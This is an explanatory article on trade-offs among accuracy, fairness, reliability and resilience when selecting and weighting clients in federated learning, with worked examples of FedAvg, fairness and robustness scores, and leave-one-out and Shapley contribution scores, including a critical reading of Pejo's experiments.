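# Trade-offs among accuracy, fairness, reliability and resilience when selecting and weighting federated clients

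## How a federated model is built and how its qualities are measured

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends a coordinating server only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a global model and sends it back for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Google, Apple and Meta have since put such systems into production, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) in *Federated Learning in Practice*. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a more recent use, training a large language model across three US nuclear security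 laboratories.

The server shapes the model mainly by choosing which clients take part (selection) and how much each client's update counts (the aggregation weight). Operators mostly make both choices to improve accuracy. But an accurate model can still favour one group of people over another, change its answer when the input is slightly noisy, or be fooled by inputs that someone has deliberately altered. Clients affect these qualities unevenly, so a selection or weighting rule that improves one quality may worsen another. Whether it does depends partly on the data and partly on how people define the qualities.

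### One training round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round of training into five steps. First, the server samples some of the eligible clients. Those clients download the current global model. Each client then trains the model locally, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small corrections to the parameters based on a handful of examples at a time. The server combines the results, sometimes dropping the slowest clients once enough have reported. Finally, it uses the combined results to update the global model and starts the next round.

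Client selection affects the model even when the server samples at random. A phone may qualify only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, which tends to happen at night. The phones available at any given hour therefore tend to be in regions where it is night.

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or sensors, up to ten billion of them. A server typically selects 50 to 5,000 per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds. At least 5% of those selected are expected to drop out, and any given device will probably take part only once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, which are almost always reachable and have known identities. Rules that depend on a client's track record mostly belong to the cross-silo setting, because a server can record how a hospital's updates behave over time but has no way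 to address an individual phone.

The standard rule for combining the results is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues. If $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of training examples on client $k$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ that client's model after local training, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}.$$

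The weights $p_k$ add up to one, so averaging the models gives the same result as adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model. (The original pseudocode divides by the number of examples on all clients, selected or not. Those shares add up to one only when everyone takes part, hence the denominator above.)

In this example, three clients train a single parameter. Client A has 600 examples, B has 300 and C has 100. After local training, A's update raises the parameter by 0.20, B's lowers it by 0.10 and C's lowers it by 0.60.

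| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, all three selected | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| FedAvg, only A and B selected | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | +0.10 |
| FedAvg, only B and C selected | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.225 |
| Equal weights, all three selected | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

FedAvg with all three clients raises the parameter, even though two of the three updates lower it. Leaving out A lowers it instead, and so does weighting all three clients equally. Selection sets some clients' weights to zero for the round and increases the remaining weights to make up the difference.

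Weighting clients by dataset size suits FedAvg's aim of minimising the average loss over all training examples, because it makes every example count the same wherever it sits. Equal weights make every client count the same instead. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) notes that both conventions are in use, and neither is neutral. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) points out that under size weighting, a large client whose local model is biased can pass that bias on to everyone.

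FedAvg deployments also commonly use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. This protects privacy but makes it harder to inspect clients individually.

Training with more clients per round takes fewer rounds, with diminishing returns. McMahan and colleagues split MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, among 100 clients so that most held only two digits. A small network needed 3,275 rounds to reach 97% accuracy with one client per round, 664 with ten, and 380 with all 100.

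### Clients whose data differ

That digit experiment is an extreme case of non-IID data, in which client datasets do not look like random samples from one common pool. ("IID" stands for independent and identically distributed.) Avent and colleagues distinguish five kinds of difference between clients. The mix of labels can vary, as when photographs show kangaroos only in Australia and in zoos. Inputs can vary, as when people write the same words with different strokes. The same label can look different from place to place, as a parked car does in a snowy region. The same input can deserve different labels, since two people may finish a sentence differently. Some clients also have far more data than others.

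Differences like these often slow training, but not always. In one configuration, with ten of 100 clients per round, McMahan and colleagues needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on MNIST when they shuffled the data evenly, and 229 rounds with the two-digit split. On a next-character task built from Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, training reached the target accuracy faster on the natural, very uneven split (41 rounds) than on a balanced, shuffled version (192 rounds). The researchers conjecture that a few roles with many lines made long local training especially useful.

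Most researchers have no real federation to experiment on, so they cut up an ordinary dataset. The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class proportions as

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

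where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ controls how similar the clients are. As $\alpha$ grows very large, every client's mix approaches $p$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore means more unequal clients.

A second version takes each class in turn and divides it among the $M$ clients, with proportions drawn from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \mathbf{1}_M)$. *FedLTLib* (2026), a benchmark for data with rare classes, uses this version and notes that a small $\alpha$ can leave a client with no examples of some classes. Papers do not always make clear which version they use, and the same $\alpha$ means different things in each, so a reported value of 0.5 is hard to interpret without the formula. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the version of Hsu and colleagues gives each class a parameter of only 0.05, and two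 random examples from the same client share a class about 70% of the time on average. In the class-by-class version with many clients, the figure is about 25%. If the clients were identical, it would be 10%.

Hsu and colleagues ran FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients holding 500 images each. Accuracy dropped as $\alpha$ shrank, most steeply when each client held close to a single class. With five clients per round, it fell to around 35%, against 86% for training on the pooled data. When they added momentum, a running accumulation of past updates, to the server's update step, accuracy in the same setting stayed above 75%. The clients' data differed as much as before, so a large part of the loss came from the optimisation method. Other trade-offs observed only under plain FedAvg may have the same cause.

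A Dirichlet split also varies only the label mix. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) measures how far apart simulated clients are in their labels and in the appearance of their images. On Tiny ImageNet with ten clients, a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$ gave a label divergence of 0.572, and a split based on image features gave a similar 0.655. But the feature-based split put the clients nearly 18 times further apart in appearance, by a standard distance between distributions (0.097 against 0.0055). Aggregation methods ranked differently under the two splits. A method that performs best on Dirichlet splits therefore copes with skewed labels, but it may not be the best choice for hospitals with different scanners.

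Federated learning research relies heavily on simulated clients. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the relevant domain. Most simulated clients by splitting up familiar benchmark datasets.

### Four qualities, computed on ten records

*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) defines four scores for a global model $M$, each between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The server needs a test set of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$. For a model that approves or refuses loans, let 1 stand for approval, the favourable prediction, and let $S$ be a group that shares a sensitive attribute such as sex.

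$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[M(x) = y]$$

$$\text{fairness} = 1 - \bigl|\Pr[M(x)=1 \mid x \in S] - \Pr[M(x)=1 \mid x \notin S]\bigr|$$

$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \Pr[M(x+n) \neq M(x)], \quad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma)$$

$$\text{resilience} = 1 - \Pr[M(x+a) \neq M(x) \mid M(x) = y]$$

The quantity between the bars in the fairness score is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives the favourable answer, regardless of who deserved it. In the reliability score, $n$ is random Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. In the resilience score, $a$ is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the model err. Pejo generates it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. The resilience score counts only inputs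 that the model classified correctly before the perturbation.

Here are ten invented loan applications, five from men and five from women. The last two columns give the model's decision after random noise and after an attack. A dash marks a record that the model got wrong from the start. The resilience score leaves these records out.

| Record | Group | True label | Prediction | With noise | Under attack |
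|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | man | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 5 | man | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | woman | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right on eight of the ten records, all but 4 and 7, so its accuracy is 0.8. It approves four of five men and one of five women. The parity gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the fairness score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Noise changes the prediction on records 4, 7 and 9, so reliability is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The attack overturns four of the eight correct predictions (records 2, 5, 6 and 9), so resilience is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

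On records 4 and 7 the noise happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one, but the reliability score still drops because it measures consistency, not correctness. Pejo intended this. The more common measure, accuracy under attack, combines accuracy and resilience. Here the model is right and stays right on four of ten records, so it scores 0.4, which is its accuracy times its resilience (0.8 × 0.5). A more accurate model would score higher on that measure without resisting attacks any better.

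Both scores also depend on the strength of the disturbance. Pejo used $\sigma = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 images, IMDB film reviews, and ADULT, a table of census records. Noise in pixels looks like the grain in a photograph, but noise in a column that encodes marital status has little real-world equivalent. A reliability of 0.9 on census records therefore doesn't really mean the same thing as 0.9 on images.

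A second fairness measure looks only at people who deserved the favourable outcome. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) compares true positive rates, and in the form that Ezzeldin and colleagues use it is

$$\text{EOD} = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{disadvantaged}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{advantaged}}, \qquad \mathrm{TPR}_g = \Pr[M(x)=1 \mid y=1,\ x \in g],$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ is the true positive rate in group $g$. In the table the model approves one of two creditworthy women and all three creditworthy men, so the EOD is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The minus sign shows that women come off worse. *GuardFed* (2025) and other federated work take absolute values, which lose the direction.

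The measured fairness of a federated model also depends on whose records are tested. Suppose one bank sees 80 men and 20 women and the shared model approves 75% of each, while another bank sees 20 men and 80 women and the model approves 25% of each. The parity gap is zero within each bank, but across both banks the model approves 65 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, a gap of 0.30. Ezzeldin and colleagues call these local and global fairness and aim for global fairness. *pFedFair* (2025) aims for parity within each client and shows that this may require a different classifier for each one.

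### A model that always gives the same answer

A loan model that approves everybody has an accuracy of 0.5 on the ten records, since five applicants were creditworthy. It approves men and women at the same rate, so its fairness is 1 and its EOD is zero. Neither noise nor an attack can change its answers, so its reliability and resilience are both 1. This useless model beats the one in the table on fairness, reliability and resilience, and no model could score higher on those three.

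A classifier that gives every input the same answer can score well on fairness or robustness, and this problem is well known for each quality separately. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a constant predictor satisfies demographic parity by definition. For adversarial inputs, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give a contrived example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Inputs lie along a line, and the correct label alternates between narrow strips exactly as wide as the distance an attacker can move an input. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly fails on every attacked one, because the attacker can always move the input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time on both clean and attacked inputs, yet it is the best available by the usual measure of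 error under attack.

A rise in fairness, reliability or resilience is hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy changed. In Pejo's curves for CIFAR-10, the global model scored about 0.9 on reliability and resilience after the first round of training, and both scores fell to somewhere between 0.05 and 0.3 as accuracy rose. Higher accuracy may have made the model less robust, but a barely trained model that gives nearly the same answer to every photograph would produce a similar curve, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone. On ADULT, all the scores stayed fairly flat after the first round. It would help to compare models of similar accuracy and to print the scores of the best constant answer next to every result. That constant answer would also reach 0.9 on accuracy if nine in ten test records had the same label.

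Some of the tension between accuracy and fairness is still real, and it depends on the fairness measure. In the table, three of five men and two of five women were creditworthy, so even a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 0.2. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves that under exact demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. That difference is 0.2 here, and no choice of clients or weights can lower this minimum. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed equal opportunity partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Perfect prediction is rarely possible, though. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that when the inputs do not fully determine the label, there are data distributions for which a model that satisfies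 equal opportunity can be no more accurate than one that always gives the same answer.

### What "fairness" and "robustness" can mean

The fairness score above measures group fairness, which concerns groups of people. It is one of four senses of fairness that Taik and colleagues distinguish in the federated literature. Performance fairness, or client fairness, means that the global model works about equally well for every client, regardless of who is in its data. Participation fairness means that clients get a chance to take part in training at all, for instance through a minimum number of rounds per client. Collaborative fairness means that clients' rewards match their contributions. This requires a contribution score, which measures how much each client raises or lowers a chosen measure of the global model.

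These senses of fairness can conflict. One way to reward a hospital that contributes a lot is to give it a better model than the others get, but performance fairness is meant to remove that inequality. Neither sense has much to do with sex or race. A model could be 85% accurate at every hospital and still miss more disease in women than in men at each of them.

Papers also use similar labels for different kinds of fairness. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list seven notions of fairness and use "client-level fairness" to refer to who gets to participate. Ezzeldin and colleagues use the nearly identical "client-based fairness" for equal performance across clients. The formula is therefore a safer guide to what a paper means than the label.

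"Robustness" has at least three senses. Two are the reliability and resilience defined above, which Pejo complains that researchers often lump together. The third concerns the training process rather than the finished model's inputs, and the threat is a Byzantine client, which may send any update. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing defences, includes malice, hardware faults and corrupted data among the causes. Surveys of federated learning tend to use this third sense. Huang and colleagues divide threats to robustness into attacks that wreck the global model's general performance and backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) also treats malicious participants as a central concern. The remedy in this literature is robust aggregation, which combines updates so that a minority of bad clients cannot control the result. Honest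 training gives no protection against adversarial inputs, so a server could screen out every malicious client and still produce a model that a slightly altered photograph can fool.

A trade-off found under one of these meanings may not hold under another. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports a conflict between fairness and resistance to adversarial inputs. It measures fairness as accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in every group. The loan model above meets that standard, with one error among five men and one among five women, but its demographic parity gap is 0.6. A penalty on that gap would have changed the model a great deal, while a penalty on unequal error rates would not have changed it.

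Pejo, working with demographic parity, found something closer to the reverse. On ADULT with four unequal clients, the clients that contributed more to fairness also tended to contribute more to reliability and resilience. The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of fairness and concern different things, one being how a fairness penalty affects a model and the other how clients rank. Four clients are also very few for a correlation. Neither result is enough to predict whether fairness and resilience will conflict in a new federation without measuring both there.

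## Scoring each client on each quality

The accuracy, fairness, reliability and resilience scores describe a finished model. To improve one of them by selecting or reweighting clients, an operator first has to know which clients raise it and which lower it. The usual way to measure this is with contribution scores, commonly leave-one-out scores or Shapley values. Researchers have almost always computed these for accuracy or loss alone, but Pejo computed both kinds for all four qualities.

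### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Suppose a server has three clients, and has the accuracy and fairness of the model that each possible group of them would train, as well as those of the starting model, which none of them has trained. The numbers below are invented, and fairness is one minus the demographic parity gap.

| Clients taking part | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.90 |
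| A | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| A, B | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| A, C | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| B, C | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Adding A to any group makes the model more accurate and less fair.

A leave-one-out score is the change in a measure $v$ when one client $k$ leaves the full group $N$:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_v(k) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{k\}).$$

Without client A, accuracy would be 0.66 instead of 0.80, so A scores 0.14. This method takes little computation because it needs only one extra model per client, but it undervalues clients whose data overlap. If two hospitals hold copies of the same records, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even if the model would be useless without the pair.

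The Shapley value, which dates from 1953 and comes from the theory of how partners should divide a joint profit, handles this case better. Imagine that the clients join one at a time and that each gets credit for the change when it joins. Since the credit depends on who was there already, the Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which the clients could join. For $K$ clients,

$$\phi_k(v) = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[ v(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}) - v(P_k^{\pi}) \bigr],$$

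where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of clients that come before $k$ in order $\pi$. Three clients can join in six orders. For accuracy, the credits are:

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B, A, C | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B, C, A | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| C, A, B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
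| Average (Shapley value) | 0.167 | 0.077 | 0.057 |

The two hospitals with identical records would now share the credit equally, because each joins before the other in half of the orders. The same calculation for fairness completes the picture:

| Client | Accuracy, leave-one-out | Accuracy, Shapley | Fairness, leave-one-out | Fairness, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.167 | −0.08 | −0.108 |
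| B | 0.06 | 0.077 | 0.02 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

A is the best client for accuracy and the worst for fairness, whichever method the server uses.

The Shapley value is the only score with all four of the following properties. The clients' scores add up to the total change, here 0.30 for accuracy (the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.22). Clients with the same effect on every group of other clients get the same score. A client that never changes the measure gets zero. If a measure is the sum of two others, each client's score on it is the sum of its scores on those two.

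The last property is useful when an operator has several qualities to weigh. If accuracy and fairness get equal weight, A's combined score is 0.029, behind B at 0.052 and C at 0.054. A comes first only if accuracy gets more than 60% of the weight. So the operator can't rank A against the others without first deciding how much weight to give accuracy relative to fairness.

Contribution scores are also a rough guide to what happens when clients leave. Dropping A alone changes accuracy and fairness by exactly its leave-one-out scores, while its Shapley values overstate both effects. Dropping B and C together lowers fairness by 0.12, from 0.87 to 0.75, but their leave-one-out scores add up to a loss of 0.07 and their Shapley values to a loss of 0.08. An operator who plans to remove several clients should test the reduced group directly.

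### Three shortcuts to the Shapley value

An exact Shapley value requires a separate, complete federated training run for every group of clients, and $K$ clients form $2^K$ groups. Ten clients form 1,024 groups and 20 form more than a million, so the exact calculation is impractical for organisations that find a single run expensive.

*GTG-Shapley* (Guided Truncation Gradient Shapley; Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed an approximation that avoids the extra training and most of the extra testing.

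Its first shortcut is to rebuild models from updates that the server already has. Suppose the global model at the start of a round is $M$ and client $i$, with $n_i$ training examples, sends the update $\Delta_i$. The server approximates the model that a group $S$ would have produced by

$$M_S = M + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}\, \Delta_i.$$

This is FedAvg applied only to the group's updates. The server tests the rebuilt models, computes Shapley values for the round, and adds them up over all rounds.

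The result is not quite the original Shapley value, because a model rebuilt "without A" in round eight still starts from a global model that A helped to train in the first seven rounds. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) justifies adding up the scores from each round by citing the Shapley value's linearity, the last of the four properties. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) object that linearity has little practical relevance here, because each update depends on the ones before it.

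In their own experiments, though, the approximation ranked clients almost the same way as true Shapley values from full retraining. The researchers tested it with nine clients on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Round-by-round Shapley values had a correlation of 0.97 or higher with the true values on every dataset, while leave-one-out scores reached only 0.48 to 0.75. The comparison put leave-one-out at some disadvantage, since the researchers computed it from a single round.

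Rebuilding models avoids the extra training, but the server still has to test them. When Liu and colleagues profiled a version that tests every group in every round, testing took about 98.5% of the time. Their second shortcut, truncation, skips tests that are unlikely to matter. If the global model's score hardly changes in a round, the server skips the round and gives every client zero for it. Within a round, the server adds clients in order and stops once the partial group scores about as well as the full group. In the order A, B, C above, accuracy reaches 0.78 after two clients. With a threshold of 0.03, that is close enough to the full group's 0.80, so C gets zero for this order instead of 0.02.

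The third shortcut is guided sampling. The server uses only some of the possible orders, and a purely random sample might too often put one client near the end, where it can improve the model only slightly. GTG-Shapley therefore rotates the clients through the first few places and shuffles the rest. It keeps sampling until the estimates change by less than 5% on average.

Liu and colleagues tested GTG-Shapley with ten clients on MNIST. When all clients had similar data, it was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method. Its estimates stayed within 0.01 of the true Shapley values in four of the five settings, including those with noisy labels and noisy images. In the fifth, where clients held different mixes of digits, the error was larger, but GTG-Shapley still outperformed the other methods. Removing guided sampling made it less accurate in all five settings.

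These tests covered accuracy only, and truncation is riskier for the other qualities. Most honest updates raise accuracy, so a small total change usually means that every client had little effect. But total fairness can stay level because the clients' effects cancel out. In the example, it falls by only 0.03, while A's Shapley value is −0.108. A server that skipped rounds with a change below 0.05 would give A a fairness score of zero. Pejo used a much smaller threshold, 0.001, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

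Scoring resilience also takes far more computation than scoring accuracy. Testing accuracy takes one pass through the model per record. A 40-step attack, like the one Pejo used on two datasets, needs a gradient at every step, and the server has to repeat the attack for every rebuilt model.

### Pejo's experiments on four qualities

Pejo trained models on three kinds of data, with 4 and with 20 clients. The clients' data were either IID or made unequal with a Dirichlet distribution ($\alpha = 0.5$). Each run lasted ten rounds under FedAvg, and Pejo ran every experiment five times.

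| Dataset | Training / test records | Model | Attack: maximum change, steps | Groups for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT (census records) | 40,000 / 10,000 | small neural network | 0.3, 40 steps | sex |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 30,000 / 8,000 | network with six convolutional layers | 0.3, 40 steps | greyscale and colour images |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 20,000 / 5,000 | small network on sentence embeddings | 0.0015, 5 steps | none |

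Some of these choices limit what the scores can mean. CIFAR-10 has no sensitive attribute, so Pejo turned 5% of the images in each class grey and treated them as a group. Both groups therefore have the same mix of classes, with about a tenth of the images in each class. If a model predicted "ship" for a tenth of the colour images and none of the grey ones, the parity gap would still be only 0.10. The fairness score was extremely high and almost constant during training, which left little room for the clients' scores to differ. Only the ADULT results measure fairness between groups of people.

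The attack on photographs was very strong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers commonly allow on CIFAR-10. For IMDB, the model receives each review as a list of 512 numbers. Noise and attacks presumably alter those numbers rather than the text, so the results may not carry over to reviews with typing errors or reworded sentences.

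On IMDB, the global model's reliability stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 during training and its resilience between 0.05 and 0.4. Neither score showed a clear trend, whereas both fell steeply on CIFAR-10.

Pejo left the first round out of the contribution scores because the large improvement over an untrained model would have outweighed the changes in the other nine rounds. That is reasonable, but on ADULT the model learned the task well in the first round and hardly changed afterwards. The ADULT scores therefore leave out most of the learning and measure only the clients' small effects on a nearly finished model.

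The clients' scores were mostly positive and varied a lot between repetitions. Some clients that clearly improved the model on one quality did nothing for another, or harmed it. To see whether this was a general pattern, Pejo computed the rank correlation between the clients' accuracy scores and their scores on each other quality. These are the results for non-IID clients:

| Dataset, clients | Method | Fairness | Reliability | Resilience |
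|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT, 4 | GTG-Shapley | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| ADULT, 4 | leave-one-out | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| ADULT, 20 | GTG-Shapley | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| ADULT, 20 | leave-one-out | −0.21 | −0.34 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | GTG-Shapley | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | leave-one-out | 0.05 | −0.37 | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | GTG-Shapley | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | leave-one-out | −0.04 | −0.37 | −0.55 |
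| IMDB, 4 | GTG-Shapley | – | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| IMDB, 4 | leave-one-out | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| IMDB, 20 | GTG-Shapley | – | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| IMDB, 20 | leave-one-out | – | 0.11 | −0.06 |

### Are the scores independent?

Pejo concludes from the GTG-Shapley results that the scores for the other qualities are largely independent of the accuracy score, since the correlations are below 0.1 in size "with a few exceptions". But 11 of the 32 GTG-Shapley correlations exceed 0.1 in size when the IID settings are included, which is more than a few. All 11 come from the experiments with four clients, which produced 16 of the 32 correlations.

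Four clients are too few to show whether the rankings conflict or are independent. When two rankings of $n$ clients are unrelated, their rank correlation still varies by chance with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four clients and 0.23 for 20. If each published figure is an average over five independent runs, the standard deviations shrink to about 0.26 and 0.10. The largest GTG-Shapley correlation, −0.39 for resilience on CIFAR-10, is then only one and a half standard deviations from zero, so it is weak evidence of a conflict. The small correlations from four clients are equally weak evidence of independence.

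The experiments with 20 clients are more informative, but the two methods disagree. All 16 GTG-Shapley correlations are below 0.1 in absolute value, while nine of the 16 leave-one-out correlations are above it. For non-IID clients on CIFAR-10, leave-one-out gives −0.37 for reliability and −0.55 for resilience, compared with −0.04 and −0.03 for GTG-Shapley. The −0.55 is unlikely to be due to chance, since even in a single run with 20 clients, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation that large only about 1% of the time.

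Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that Shapley values computed round by round came much closer to the truth than leave-one-out scores. That result may not carry over to GTG-Shapley, because they tested every group of clients in each round, had nine clients, and scored the usual kind of model performance. GTG-Shapley with 20 clients samples a tiny fraction of the possible orders and replaces small effects with zeros. Both steps add error, and random error in two sets of scores pulls the correlation between them towards zero. The near-zero GTG-Shapley correlations could therefore mean that the qualities are independent or that the scores are noisy.

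It is also unclear how many orders Pejo sampled. The paper describes a setting of 0.05 as the portion sampled. If that means 5% of all possible orders, it would be about one of the 24 orders for four clients and around $10^{17}$ orders for 20 clients, which no computer could test. The setting may instead refer to the 5% stopping rule of Liu and colleagues.

The negative correlations from leave-one-out also need an explanation, and they may simply reflect how far the model has been trained. On CIFAR-10, a barely trained model was highly reliable and resilient, possibly because it gave nearly the same answer to every image. A client that moves the model away from that state raises accuracy and lowers the other two scores, even if its data is not especially fragile. To separate this explanation from fragile client data, one could compute exact Shapley values for all four qualities in a federation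 of five or six clients and compare models at equal accuracy.

The other qualities are not independent either, although Pejo's abstract describes the dimensions as "largely independent from each other". With four non-IID clients, reliability and resilience scores correlated above 0.5 on every dataset. That makes sense, since both measure how easily a change in the input changes the answer.

Even if accuracy and resilience scores were independent, there would be no trade-off between them. A server that picked the ten most accurate of 20 clients would get clients that were, on average, as resilient as all 20. A trade-off requires a negative correlation, or at least individual clients like A that matter a great deal and score high on one quality but low on the other.

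Pejo's practical conclusion holds whether the true correlations are zero or negative. Ranking clients by accuracy does not identify the ones that help with the other qualities, so an operator who cares about fairness or resilience has to measure it. The experiments do not show how much an operator could gain by acting on the scores, because Pejo did not retrain any model with clients chosen by score.

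### Scores that change with the aggregation rule and with chance

A ranking of clients is of little use if it changes whenever the server repeats the training. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, tested whether rankings by accuracy score change in this way, using more than 20,000 training runs in which all the clients were honest. They compared eight aggregation rules, with up to 70 random seeds for each combination of dataset, data split and length of local training. The rules included FedAvg, versions with momentum or adaptive step sizes, and three that limit the influence of unusual updates.

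In experiments with three clients, two rules could differ by as much as 50 percentage points in the share of the total score they gave the same client. Even FedAvg, which agreed with the other rules more often than most, differed from some of them by up to 30 points. Making the clients more alike did not eliminate these differences.

Part of this disagreement is probably legitimate. The aggregation rule Krum, for example, builds each round's global model from a single client's update and discards the rest. A client that Krum rarely picks has little effect on the model, so a low score describes its influence correctly, though it would be a poor measure of the quality of its data. An operator who changes the aggregation rule should expect to recompute the scores.

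Geimer and colleagues judged the scores against each client's share of the training data, which they took as its true contribution. Shapley scores under most rules were much more accurate than an equal split when the clients' datasets differed greatly in size. When the datasets were almost the same size, an equal split was more accurate than the scores under any of the eight rules, because scoring nearly identical clients mainly adds noise.

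Dataset size is a convenient standard, but using it assumes that every record is equally useful. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021), which also compares scores with dataset size, argues that Shapley-based scores undervalue clients with rare data. Fairness and resilience have no similar standard, since a client with many records may well make the model less fair.

*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) tested GTG-Shapley with five clients on CIFAR-10 over ten repetitions. In one experiment, a single client held 51% of the data. Its average share of the credit was the lowest of the five under FedAvg, at 0.187, but the highest under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps local models close to the global one, at 0.215. The paper calls GTG-Shapley comparatively stable here because statistical tests found no significant difference between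 the aggregation rules. But the scores varied by about 0.03 between repetitions, and all five clients were within about 0.03 of one another, so it is equally fair to conclude that the clients could not be distinguished by their scores.

A second experiment had a known right answer. Client 1 kept its correct labels, client 5 had completely random ones, and the three in between had increasing amounts of noise. Under FedAvg, GTG-Shapley gave the largest share to client 4, three quarters of whose labels the researchers had reassigned at random:

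| Score under FedAvg | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with reassigned labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| GTG-Shapley | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Similarity to the combined update | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |

The last row is a simpler score, based on the angle between a client's update and the combined update. It ranked the clients correctly, but it depends on most clients being good because it gives higher scores to clients whose updates agree with the group. Under Krum, it gave two of the noisiest clients the highest scores.

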